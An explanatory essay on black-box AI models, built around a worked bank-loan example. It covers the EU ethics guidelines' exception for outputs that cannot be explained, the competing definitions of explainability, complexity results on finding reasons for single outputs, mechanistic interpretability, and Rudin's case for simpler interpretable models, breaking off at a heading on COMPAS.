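# Black-Box AI Models and What Can Stand In for an Explanation

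## The rule for outputs that cannot be explained, and the words it uses

A black-box AI model is one whose outputs a given person cannot trace to understandable reasons, because its workings are secret, too complex, or both. Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan of €10,000. The bank feeds some three hundred facts about her into a model, which returns a single number, an estimated 9% chance that she will fail to repay. The bank lends to nobody above 6%, so it turns her down. When she asks why, the loan officer and the engineers who built the model can give her the number and the limit, but none of them can tell her what about her led to an estimate of 9% rather than 5%.

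Ethics and law both bear on what the bank owes her in place of a reason. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) offers a European answer to the ethical question in a short passage about outputs that nobody can explain. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 experts whom the Commission had appointed in 2018, presented the guidelines on 8 April 2019.

### The passage of April 2019

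The guidelines rest on four principles, which Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, lists as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. (Nathalie Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission.) Explicability asks for transparent processes, openly stated capabilities and purposes, and decisions that someone can explain, as far as possible, to the people they affect. Without that information, the group reasoned, nobody can properly contest a decision. Then comes the exception, which makes four separate claims:

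1. An explanation of why a model produced a particular output, and of which combination of inputs led to it, is not always possible.
2. Such cases are "black box" cases and need special attention.
3. Other measures may then be necessary, for example traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights.
4. How much explicability a system needs depends heavily on the context and on how severe the consequences are if the output is wrong.

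A footnote illustrates the point about severity by contrasting inaccurate shopping recommendations, which raise little ethical concern, with a system that evaluates whether a convicted offender should get parole.

One can accept some of this and reject the rest. The claim that explanations are sometimes impossible is a claim of fact, and it leaves open who can't explain the output and how much effort they have made. The bank's engineers might need a month to explain a decision that the loan officer can't explain in an afternoon. And if a simpler model would have predicted defaults just as well, the bank is responsible for the difficulty because it chose the more complex one.

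The "other measures" are substitute measures, which a regulator or an organisation accepts in place of a direct explanation of an output. Traceability means keeping records from which someone can reconstruct the data, the model version and the steps behind an output. With good records, the bank might discover that a missed payment on the applicant's file belonged to somebody else. Auditability means that someone other than the maker can examine a system's data, design and behaviour. An auditor might find that the model turns down people from one district far more often than their repayments warrant. Through open communication, the bank could tell the applicant how often the model's estimates are wrong. These measures would help her, but she would still not know why the answer was 9%.

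On a plain reading, the proviso about fundamental rights means that no amount of record-keeping makes a discriminatory lending system acceptable. But someone has to find out whether the system discriminates, and with a black box they cannot check by looking at the model's reasons. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair, but that it is hard to determine whether an opaque one is. The measures that stand in for the missing explanation therefore also have to supply the evidence that the proviso is met.

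Severity covers how bad the consequences of a wrong output are, how many people they affect and whether anyone can undo them. The footnote gives the two ends of the range, and the loan falls somewhere between. A wrongful refusal might leave the applicant without a car she needs for work, though another bank may lend to her next week. The group offered no scale for cases like this. It also tied the need for explicability to the consequences of errors, which leaves out an applicant whom the model scored correctly but who would still like to know why.

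The group asks for more explicability the worse an error would be, but a black box cannot supply reasons for an individual output. The passage can support either the view that an organisation should at some point give up the model or the view that it may always rely on records and audits instead.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published that December, did not contain the exception for black boxes that appears in the final text. Its principle of explicability required AI systems to be auditable and comprehensible to people at varying levels of expertise. Smuha recounts that the group received more than 500 public comments and met with representatives of the member states between the draft and the final version. The draft already recognized that stakes matter, contrasting song recommendations with the recommendation of a critical medical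 treatment. The group also observed that money may compensate for a wrongly rejected claim for medicine, whereas after discrimination an explanation and an apology may matter at least as much. If that is right, the need for reasons depends on the kind of wrong as well as its size, a point the 2019 passage does not take up.

In July 2020 the group reworked the passage for a self-assessment checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). Two small changes made the wording worse than it was in 2019. "Explicability measures" became "explainability measures", although a log file is not an explanation by itself. The sentence on severity now refers to consequences "to human life". Taken literally, that leaves the loan outside the rule, because a refusal does not threaten anyone's life. A more generous reader will take "human life" to mean how a person's life goes, which would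 bring the loan back under the rule.

### What the bank's model does

A *model* is the part of an AI system that turns inputs into outputs. It is a formula, or a very long chain of formulas, that a computer applies in the same way to every case.

An *input feature* is one fact about the case in a form the model can use, normally a number, such as monthly income, years at the current address, or late payments in the past two years. Somebody has to produce these numbers, a step called feature engineering. The *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, an official glossary from the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council, describes it as extracting numeric representations from raw data and transforming them into a suitable format. The three hundred features on the applicant's file therefore reflect choices about how to describe her.

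A *parameter* is a number inside the model that determines how the features affect its output. In machine learning, a computer usually sets the parameters, rather than a person setting them by hand. It adjusts them until the model's outputs fit a large set of past cases, called the training data, as closely as it can. For the bank, the past cases are earlier borrowers and whether they repaid.

The *output* is whatever the model produces, such as a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or a piece of text. Here it is the 9% estimate, which the bank cannot explain. The refusal came from the bank's own 6% limit, which it can explain, for example by saying that it expects to lose money above 6%.

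A toy example shows what an explanation looks like when there is one. Imagine that the bank had used a scorecard with three features and three parameters:

score = 4 × (monthly income in hundreds of euros) + 5 × (years at address) − 30 × (late payments)

The pass mark is 80. The applicant earns €2,800 a month, has lived at her address for three years and has paid late twice, so her score is 112 + 15 − 60 = 67, and she fails. Anyone can work out why by hand. Each late payment took 30 points off her score, and with one fewer she would have scored 97 and got the loan. She can check the facts, dispute the late payments, or argue that 30 points is too harsh.

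Suppose the model the bank actually used has a hundred thousand parameters. In that model, the effect of a late payment depends on her income, her rent, the age of her accounts and many other things at once. No single parameter gives that effect, and printing out all of them would not help the engineers find it.

Definitions of "black box" also differ on this point. REFRAIME's online glossary repeats a 2022 definition from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service: a system that one can view in terms of its inputs and outputs, without any knowledge of its internal workings. By that definition, the model is a black box to the applicant but not to the engineers, who can see all its workings. The expert group's definition makes it a black box to everyone, because nobody can say why it produced this output. Opening the files would remove the obstacle of secrecy but not that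 of complexity.

### Four words that sound alike

*Explainability* is how well someone can tell a person why a model produced a particular output. *Interpretability* is how well a person can understand the model's inner workings. The scorecard has both. A model can also become more explainable without becoming more interpretable. For example, an engineer may apply a second method to the bank's model and get some account of the 9%, but the model's inner workings will be as baffling as before.

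*Transparency* concerns whether information is available about who built the system, from what data, for what use, and what it produced in a given case. A bank could publish all of that, parameters included, and still be unable to give a reason for the output. *Explicability* is the widest of the four terms and the least familiar. The expert group noted in its draft that "explainability" is the usual term in the literature, and that it took "explicability" from Luciano Floridi and colleagues. They had introduced the word in 2018 to cover both intelligibility and explainability, and so capture the need for transparency and accountability. The change of word in the 2020 checklist was a loss because explicability easily covers records and audits.

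Other sources define these words inconsistently. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human. For interpretability, it cites IBM, which applies the word to understanding a model's inner workings. NIST reverses these meanings. It uses explainability for a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability for the meaning of the system's output in light of its purpose. According to NIST, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did and what the decision means to the user.

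This disagreement can leave a refused applicant without an explanation even when the bank and its vendor are both honest. Suppose the vendor assures the bank that its model is explainable. A bank that follows the Financial Stability Institute's paper will expect reasons for individual refusals, but a vendor that follows NIST may have promised only a description of how the model works.

Financial authorities also disagree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that there is no commonly agreed definition of explainability and give several. US regulators define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which is close to NIST's sense. The OECD focuses on the people affected, who should get easy-to-understand information showing them how the system arrived at an outcome. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as the extent to which people can understand the workings of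 a model in non-technical terms. The glossary of the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* is even less helpful, since it defines interpretability as "comprehensibility, explainability, or understandability".

### Who wants to know, and what

Part of the confusion has a decent excuse. Different people ask for explanations, and they are not asking for the same thing.

The developer wants to find faults. If a glitch in the training data has led the model to penalise everyone who opened an account in March, the developer needs to see that and repair it. NIST points out that explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor. An explanation for the developer can be highly technical, and one about the model's general behaviour is often more useful than one about a single applicant.

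The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions, in this case the bank. It wants to know whether it can rely on the model and when it should not. In 2011 guidance reviewed by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, US banking regulators said that the business units using a model should be able to question its assumptions when outputs do not seem to make sense, which is hard for a loan officer who sees only a percentage.

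Supervisors want to be confident in the bank as a whole, which means confident that its outputs are appropriate, that it complies with the rules, and that somebody can be held accountable. This concern predates the current wave of AI. In 2001, when banks were about to win permission to use internal models for setting their capital, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision warned that a "black box" that a bank's own staff did not understand well gave no confidence in the resulting ratings. The Committee's remedy was for people inside the bank to understand the model, and it did not involve the borrower.

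The person affected by the bank's decision wants to know why it went against her, whether the facts behind it are right, and what she could dispute or change. A hundred thousand parameters would not help her. The depth of an explanation should therefore vary with its audience, as it does under 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, also covered in the review by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. Under that guidance, auditors and supervisors should get more technical detail than policyholders.

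The *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* says that those directly and indirectly affected by decisions must, to the extent possible, receive an explanation they understand, so that they can contest the decisions. But its two follow-up questions for organisations are whether they explained the decisions to the *users* and whether they continuously survey the *users* to see if they understand. ALTAI uses a separate word, "subject", for a person whom a system affects. In a bank, the user may well be the loan officer, so the bank could answer yes to both questions without ever having spoken to the applicant it refused.

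### What the law requires, and when

The guidelines are not law. The group said its draft was neither an official Commission document nor legally binding. Smuha calls adherence to the final version voluntary and acknowledges the risk that it might become an empty public-relations exercise.

Parts of them became binding through the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its requirements for systems it classes as high-risk include logging, technical documentation, information for deployers and human oversight. These requirements were to apply from August 2026 at the earliest, but the EU delayed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards against which companies would have had to show compliance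 were not ready.

| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit, employment, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Telling people that they are interacting with an AI system; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

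The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the stand-alone uses. A bank that turns the applicant down in December 2026 must already obey data-protection law and ordinary lending law, but the AI Act's high-risk duties won't apply to its model for about another year.

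## What makes a model a black box and why its outputs resist explanation

A loan officer who cannot say why the model returned 9% may be up against a vendor's contract, her own lack of training, or a calculation too large for anybody to follow. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished these obstacles in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), a paper on opacity in machine learning. The simplest is secrecy, where a company or a state hides how its model works to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the system. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code even when it is public. The third is complexity at scale, where even an expert with access to every file cannot follow the calculation. Training sets the model's parameters without making the result resemble the steps by which a person would reason.

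Hiring an expert makes up for missing expertise but, like disclosure, does nothing about scale. In *Unlocking the Black Box*, a legal analysis of the AI Act, Pavlidis (2024) lists the sources of this last obstacle: many layers of connected units, data with very many features, strong non-linearity (the effect of one input depends on the values of others), and learned representations that may not match any feature a person would recognise.

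The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a stricter definition for computer simulations in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not then know every element of it that matters to what she can learn from it. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. This standard is so demanding that the loan officer's pocket calculator is probably opaque to her. But Humphreys was right to define opacity relative to a person and a time, because a model that a bank can't understand in 2026 may be clear to its auditors, or to the same bank in 2030.

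Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist, proposed two more practical tests in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). One is whether a person could work through every step from the inputs and parameters to the output in a reasonable time. The other is whether each input, parameter and calculation, taken on its own, has a meaning that a person can understand. A model can pass one test and fail the other. Lipton pointed out that a very large linear model may be less transparent than a small neural network.

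### Four models

If the bank keeps the three-feature scorecard from the loan example secret, it is a black box to the applicant, even though the loan officer can calculate the score on paper. Publishing the scorecard would remove the obstacle, but applicants might work out the formula sooner if the bank tells them their scores. Three applicants who share their details and scores, and guess that the formula is a weighted sum, have three equations for three unknown weights.

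A linear model with 5,000 inputs is the same kind of sum, only longer. At ten seconds a multiplication, a person would need about 14 hours to reproduce one output, so in practice the model fails Lipton's stepping-through test. Each parameter looks simple, since it is the amount the score changes when one input rises by one and the others stay fixed. But in real data the others rarely stay fixed, and some parameters may exist mainly to correct for others. Even if the model is fully open, when no single fact contributed more than half a percent of the score, an accurate explanation of that score is a very long list. An analyst with a spreadsheet can sort the list in a second but may not be able to use it.

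A *random forest* is a set of decision trees that vote. Each tree is a series of questions (is the income above €2,500? any late payment this year?) ending in an answer at one of its *leaves*. Suppose the bank publishes a forest of 500 trees, each with twelve questions about the applicant, and she is refused by 290 votes to 210. Anybody can follow a single tree, but no single tree decided the result, and late payments might come up in 180 of them, next to different questions each time. Following all 6,000 questions would confirm the vote without giving her a reason for it.

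Publishing a language model's weights (its parameters) removes the secrecy about its calculation, but the calculation is still too long for a person to follow. A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each word fragment it produces. A person doing one a second would need about five hundred years per fragment. Examining single units of the network does not help much either, because each one usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. The people who trained the model have much the same difficulty as everyone else, although they can now recover some of what happens inside.

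A vendor who calls a model a black box should also say to whom it is opaque and how much of its output that person can explain.

### What "cannot be explained" can mean

When an engineer tells a bank's board that a model's output cannot be explained, she may mean any of three things. The first is that no short, true account of the output exists. The second is that a short account probably exists, but finding it would take too much computation. The third is that she has a true account, but in terms the board doesn't understand. A faster computer would help with the second problem but not the first.

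A cardiologist can teach a patient an unfamiliar concept, or a simplified version of it. Pavlidis raises the possibility that a network has learned to treat certain borrowers alike because of a pattern no one has a word for. In that case, no one can teach the concept until researchers find the pattern and work out what it is.

### Odd numbers and majorities

A toy model isolates the problem of length. It takes ten yes/no inputs and outputs yes if an odd number of them are yes, and no otherwise, a function mathematicians call *parity*. An applicant has seven yeses and three noes, so the output is yes. Changing any one of her ten answers would change the output to no, so the output can't be attributed to a single answer.

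One way to make that question exact is to look for a *sufficient reason*. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a part of the input that fixes the output whatever the rest of the input is. In one of the paper's examples, a journal's automatic system rejects a submission for having more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its content. Those two facts are a sufficient reason for the rejection, and the author knows from them what to fix.

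In the odd-number model, nine facts are never enough to determine the output, because changing the tenth always flips it. The whole input counts as a sufficient reason by definition, so the full set of ten facts is the only sufficient reason. Telling the applicant that the decision depended on everything on her form would be true but wouldn't help her.

If the same form goes to a model that takes a majority vote, the model outputs yes when at least six inputs are yes. Any six of her seven yeses guarantee that output, so there are seven shortest reasons, each six facts long, and none includes any of her three noes. An incomplete reason is also informative here. The table gives the chance of a yes when someone knows only some of her facts, starting with the yeses, and treats each of the others as equally likely to be yes or no.

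| Facts known | Odd-number model | Majority model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38% |
| 2 | 50% | 64% |
| 4 | 50% | 89% |
| 5 | 50% | 97% |
| 6 | 50% | 100% |
| 9 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

A bank with a majority-type model could give the applicant a nearly correct explanation using five facts, but with the odd-number model, even nine facts would not help her understand the decision.

Asking what she could change does not help explain the odd-number model's output, because changing any one of the ten facts would reverse it. The question therefore has ten equally good answers, and changing a second fact would undo the effect of the first. In the majority model, the output would change from yes to no only if at least two of the facts that are yes for her became no.

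"Seven is odd" is a good, short explanation for someone who knows the rule. The model as a whole is easy to understand, and only its individual outputs lack a short reason in terms of the ten facts. How long an explanation has to be therefore depends on the terms available. An analyst who never noticed the odd-number pattern and tried to write the model out as a single decision tree would need 1,024 leaves, one for every possible form.

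Most possible models have no such pattern. There are 2^1,024 ways of assigning yes or no to the 1,024 possible forms, but fewer than 2^1,001 descriptions fit into 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of plain text. So fewer than one in eight million of these models has a description that short, in any language fixed in advance. Trained models are not random draws from this collection, and real borrowers follow regularities that a model can pick up, so a credit model's outputs will seldom all be as hard to explain as those of the odd-number model. But they could easily be that hard to explain for some applicants, where the output depends on a particular combination of thirty things at once.

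### The cost of finding a short reason

Even if the applicant's refusal has a short reason, someone still has to find it. With three hundred yes/no facts, there are 2^300 sets of facts to try, a number with 91 digits, so finding the reason depends on whether there is a faster method than trying them all.

Barceló and colleagues worked out how computing time grows with the size of the model. In the table below, "feasible" means that the time grows as a fixed power of the size. For *NP-complete* problems, every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case, and nearly all computer scientists believe that this will never change. *coNP-complete* problems are the complements of NP-complete ones. A wrong claim has a refutation that is quick to check, but there is no known way to give every right claim a proof that is quick to check. *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problems would probably stay hard even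 with an instant solver for NP-complete ones.

| Question about one output | Linear model | One decision tree | Forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts fix the output? | feasible | feasible | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest change that flips it? | feasible | feasible | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that fixes it? | feasible | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

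The linear model is easy because its parameters already provide the ranking. An analyst orders the facts by how strongly each favoured the actual output, then takes them from the top until the remaining facts could not change the result even if they all favoured a different one. A laptop can do this immediately for 5,000 inputs. The resulting reason may still contain thousands of facts, so length remains a problem.

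A single tree is easier to explain in practice than it looks in the table. The applicant's answers along her path through the tree are a sufficient reason, because anyone who gives the same answers ends at the same leaf. If the path has twelve questions, that reason contains at most twelve facts. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard, but she doesn't need it.

The first row is the most troubling for neural networks. Suppose a vendor tells the bank that three facts settled the refusal. The bank can refute this by finding one possible borrower who shares those facts but gets a different output. If it searches and finds no such borrower, it still has no fast general way to confirm the claim. Depth seems to make explanation harder too. Under standard assumptions, Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest change to an input that alters the output is harder for networks of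 36 layers than for networks of 6, at least for a restricted class whose parameters do not have too many digits.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied which property of a forest causes the jump from the second column to the third. They found that it is the number of trees rather than their size, since these questions stay hard for a large forest of tiny trees. Checking a proposed reason or finding the smallest change takes on the order of m^k steps for k trees with m leaves each. For three trees with 30 leaves each, that is 27,000 steps, but for a hundred such trees it is a number with 148 digits. A bank that wants to explain its forest should therefore prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. With linear models, only two voting together are enough to make both questions hard, although a single linear model is about as easy to explain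 as a model gets.

For neural networks, guaranteeing the bank even a fairly short reason is also computationally intractable. According to *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025), it is NP-hard to find a reason that is certain to be within a factor of nearly n of the shortest one, where n is the number of inputs. This holds even in an easier version of the problem, where the remaining inputs take fixed standard values. Giving the entire input as the reason already comes within a factor of n, so even a guarantee slightly better than that is NP-hard to achieve.

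Explanations are easier to compute if the bank asks about the model as a whole. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) compared reasons for single outputs with reasons that hold on average over many cases. For a single output, learning one more fact can make the output look less certain. In the majority model, for instance, revealing one of the applicant's three noes lowers the chance of a yes. Averaged over all cases, an extra fact never lowers certainty, and this makes efficient methods possible. When the average runs over a fixed dataset, such as a bank's past borrowers, one can quickly find a set of facts from which nothing can be dropped, even for a neural network, and can get within a constant factor of the smallest such set. For individual outputs, they proved that no bounded approximation is possible in general.

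The exception in the 2019 guidelines concerns why a model produced a particular output, which is harder to explain than its decisions in general. A bank that cannot compute the reason for its decision about one applicant may well be able to compute which facts settle most of its decisions. The applicant might find that informative, but it could be entirely wrong about her case.

These theorems concern the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, and that may be a contrived model that no bank would use. They therefore don't show that any given refusal is hard to explain. For forests, researchers translate the question into a logic puzzle and pass it to a general-purpose solver, which need not hit the worst case every time. An engineer should try this before citing NP-completeness to the board. The theorems do rule out a promise, from a vendor or in a law, of a short and exact reason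 for every output of a large network.

### Tracing the steps inside a language model

Length and cost can be studied in theory, but studying vocabulary requires examining the inside of a network, which is the work of a field called *mechanistic interpretability*. The AI company Anthropic published the field's best-known attempt in March 2025, in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

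A unit in a language model seems to do many unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over many of them. To get around this, the researchers train a second, *replacement* model to reproduce the outputs of large parts of the first. It has far more units (30 million for Haiku), of which only a few are active at a time. These units, called *features*, often do correspond to something a person can name. To find the name, a researcher looks at the passages on which a feature is active. If they are all about Texas, she labels it "Texas".

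The researchers then take a prompt and draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features were active and how strongly each one raised or lowered the others. They prune the weak connections, group related features by hand, and test what is left by suppressing or boosting those features in the original model.

When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered Austin. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "say Austin", alongside a more direct path from "Dallas". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step rather than relying only on a memorised pairing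 of Dallas with Austin, and any reader can follow this explanation.

It is also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. "Satisfying" is their own judgement of their own work, so the figure is rough. The losses come in at several points:

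- The replacement model is an imperfect copy. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best version produced the same next word fragment as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. For each prompt the researchers make up the difference with correction terms that nobody can interpret.
- The method takes the model's *attention patterns* as given. These determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point. The graph therefore includes the information that moved from one place to another, but not why it moved.
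- Even a short prompt can yield a graph with millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and costs about a fifth of the behaviour explained. What is left often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which is why the researchers then simplify it by hand.

Outsiders can now repeat this work with free software, announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), that draws attribution graphs of popular models with public weights. According to the announcement, the graphs only partly reveal the steps a model took.

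*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) surveys more recent work on *circuits*, the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour. Ideally a circuit is small, the behaviour fails without it, and the circuit produces the behaviour on its own. The survey reports that circuits rarely meet all three conditions and typically explain 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. That range isn't comparable with the quarter reported by Lindsey and colleagues, who counted the prompts on which their method worked at all. The newer figure is the share explained for a behaviour whose circuit someone has already found.

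The unexplained 20–40% probably matters. Barez and colleagues note that components outside the circuit may handle edge cases. A person disputing a decision is often an edge case, since ordinary cases tend to go through without complaint. The 60–80% that researchers do explain may also be less reliable than it looks. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the circuit for the same behaviour changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts. It also cites experiments in which explanations matched the model on the prompts used to derive them but failed on new ones.

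Another approach is to build networks that are easier to trace in the first place. Barez and colleagues describe language models trained so that more than 99% of their parameters are exactly zero. These models have much smaller circuits, and experiments that switched off parts of the network confirmed that the circuits were both necessary and sufficient for the behaviours studied. But the models perform worse for their size, take far more compute to train, and are still hard to keep understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, whereas large language models have billions. A less drastic technique makes each part of an already trained model attend to fewer words, which makes its attribution graphs easier to read with little loss of performance.

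For now, then, an organisation that uses a large language model can hope for a partial account of some outputs, from specialists, after the fact. It cannot count on getting one for the output that someone happens to dispute. (The reasons a model writes out when somebody asks for them are a separate kind of evidence, with problems of their own.)

### Whether the full computation is an explanation

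An engineer may object that all of this is already explained. She has the inputs, the parameters and the order of the steps, and she can print every intermediate number up to the final output of 9%.

The engineer is right that the printout is true and complete. It is also useful, because with the model she can answer particular questions. If the applicant asks whether one fewer late payment would have got her the loan, the engineer can change that number and run the model again. A computer can easily do the roughly 4.5 million runs needed to try every combination of three facts out of three hundred, but the table of results would itself need explaining. Trying every combination of ten facts would take more than 10^18 runs.

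Going through the printout by hand wouldn't help either. The bank's model has a hundred thousand parameters, so a person doing one operation a second might finish in a little over two days. She would pass Lipton's stepping-through test, on a generous reading of "reasonable time", but she would only have reproduced the 9% she started with and still wouldn't know which facts mattered.

A more serious problem is that a printout of this kind is just as complete when the model is wrong. If the bank's model has the glitch that penalises people who opened an account in March, the printout for one of them will contain every step, correctly calculated. It will look no different in kind from the printout for someone refused on good grounds. An applicant who wants to dispute a decision needs an explanation that distinguishes these two cases. To produce one, somebody has to pick out the few steps that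 mattered and put them into words, which length, cost and vocabulary can prevent.

An auditor who has the full computation can still check that the bank ran this model on the facts from her form and got 9%. Judging whether 9% was a sensible estimate requires other evidence.

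## Whether a simpler model would have done as well

The bank cannot explain its 9% output because it chose a model with a hundred thousand parameters. The 2019 guidelines' exception for such outputs applies whether or not the organisation needed such a complex model. If a scorecard would have predicted defaults equally well, the bank could have given the applicant a reason without losing accuracy.

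### Rudin's argument

The best-known case for the simpler model comes from a computer scientist at Duke University, Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. It runs as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the fact, is not faithful. It does not match what the model actually computed.
2. When the data are structured and the features mean something to people, as income and late payments do, an interpretable model often predicts about as well as a black box.
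3. For high-stakes decisions, organisations should therefore use the interpretable model, whose explanation is the calculation itself.

Rudin supports the first premise by arguing that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be an equivalent model, so the bank could throw the original away. An explanation that matches the model on 90% of applicants is wrong about the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in. Even an explanation that matched every output could be wrong about how the model reached them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race in the data. A second method could reproduce most of its predictions from race, and would then falsely identify race as the reason for a defendant's prediction.

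This doesn't fully support Rudin's conclusion, because an explanation of one loan refusal doesn't have to reproduce the whole model. A sufficient reason, of the kind Barceló and colleagues studied, can be exactly true of one output without implying anything about the others, though finding one may be intractable for a large network. Experiments are needed to check whether the methods banks actually use give the correct reasons, and these methods do sometimes fail.

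The second premise matters more, because if the interpretable model predicts as well as the black box, the bank loses no accuracy by switching and should do so even if post-hoc explanations were perfect. The faults of those explanations affect the choice only when the black box is more accurate and the bank has to weigh the extra accuracy against what it can tell the applicant. Rudin accepted that some high-stakes use might require a black box, but had not found such a case in years of work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit.

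### Two readable models for the loan

A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules that the bank reads from the top, stopping at the first one that fits. With invented numbers, one for the loan might be:

1. Three or more late payments in the past two years: 15% risk of default.
2. Otherwise, two late payments and a monthly income below €3,000: 9%.
3. Otherwise, less than a year at the current address: 7%.
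4. Everyone else: 3%.

The applicant has paid late twice and earns €2,800, so the second rule applies to her. Its figure of 9% is above the bank's limit of 6%, so the bank refuses the loan. If she shows that one of the late payments was somebody else's, the last rule applies instead and she gets the loan.

An *additive model* gives each feature its own curve and combines the results. In the version below, each feature multiplies the odds of default, meaning the expected number of defaulters for each borrower who repays. (On a logarithmic scale the effects add up, hence the name.)

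| Fact | Her value | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 0.04 |
| Late payments | 2 | × 2.0 |
| Monthly income | €2,800 | × 1.1 |
| Years at address | 3 | × 1.12 |
| Result | – | 0.099, a 9% risk |

With one late payment, the multiplier would be 1.2 instead of 2.0, and her risk would be 5.6%, just inside the limit. The scorecard from the loan example is also additive, but it has to count every late payment as 30 points. In this model, a second late payment can count for more than the first, and the effect of income can level off above some amount. The best-known model of this type, the *explainable boosting machine*, learns its curves from data and adds joint curves for selected pairs of features.

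### Why an accurate simple model often exists

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The *Rashomon set* is the collection of these models, which *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines as

R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

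F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's error on the training data, f* is the best model, and ε is the extra error one is willing to accept. If the bank's best model misclassifies 15% of past borrowers and ε is one percentage point, every model that misclassifies at most 16% belongs to the set.

Rudin and her collaborators explain in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) why a large Rashomon set can contain simple models. They treat every possible model as a point in a space, with similar models close together. A large Rashomon set contains whole regions of good models. If every complex model has a simple one nearby, each of these regions also contains a simple model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that the larger the set, the more simple models it contains.

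The argument depends on simple models being about as accurate as complex ones, which isn't always true. For the odd-number model, a decision tree that uses only nine of the ten facts does no better than a coin toss.

Unlike that toy model, credit data are noisy. Two borrowers can have identical files, and then one loses her job and defaults. No model could have told them apart. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that this kind of noise makes Rashomon sets large. Complex models fit the accidents in noisy data and do worse on new cases, so analysts move towards simpler models, a larger share of which are about equally good. Labels for photographs have much less noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is less reason to expect a simple model to perform as well as a complex one.

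The same theory implies that another equally accurate model might have given the applicant the loan, because two models that each misclassify 15% of borrowers can disagree about as many as 30% of them. If the bank uses an interpretable model, she can learn the true reasons for her refusal, but the bank could have picked a model with different reasons. Rudin regards this freedom as an advantage because an expert can choose the model that makes the most sense, but a bank could also use it to choose the model most convenient for itself.

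### COMPAS against a short rule list

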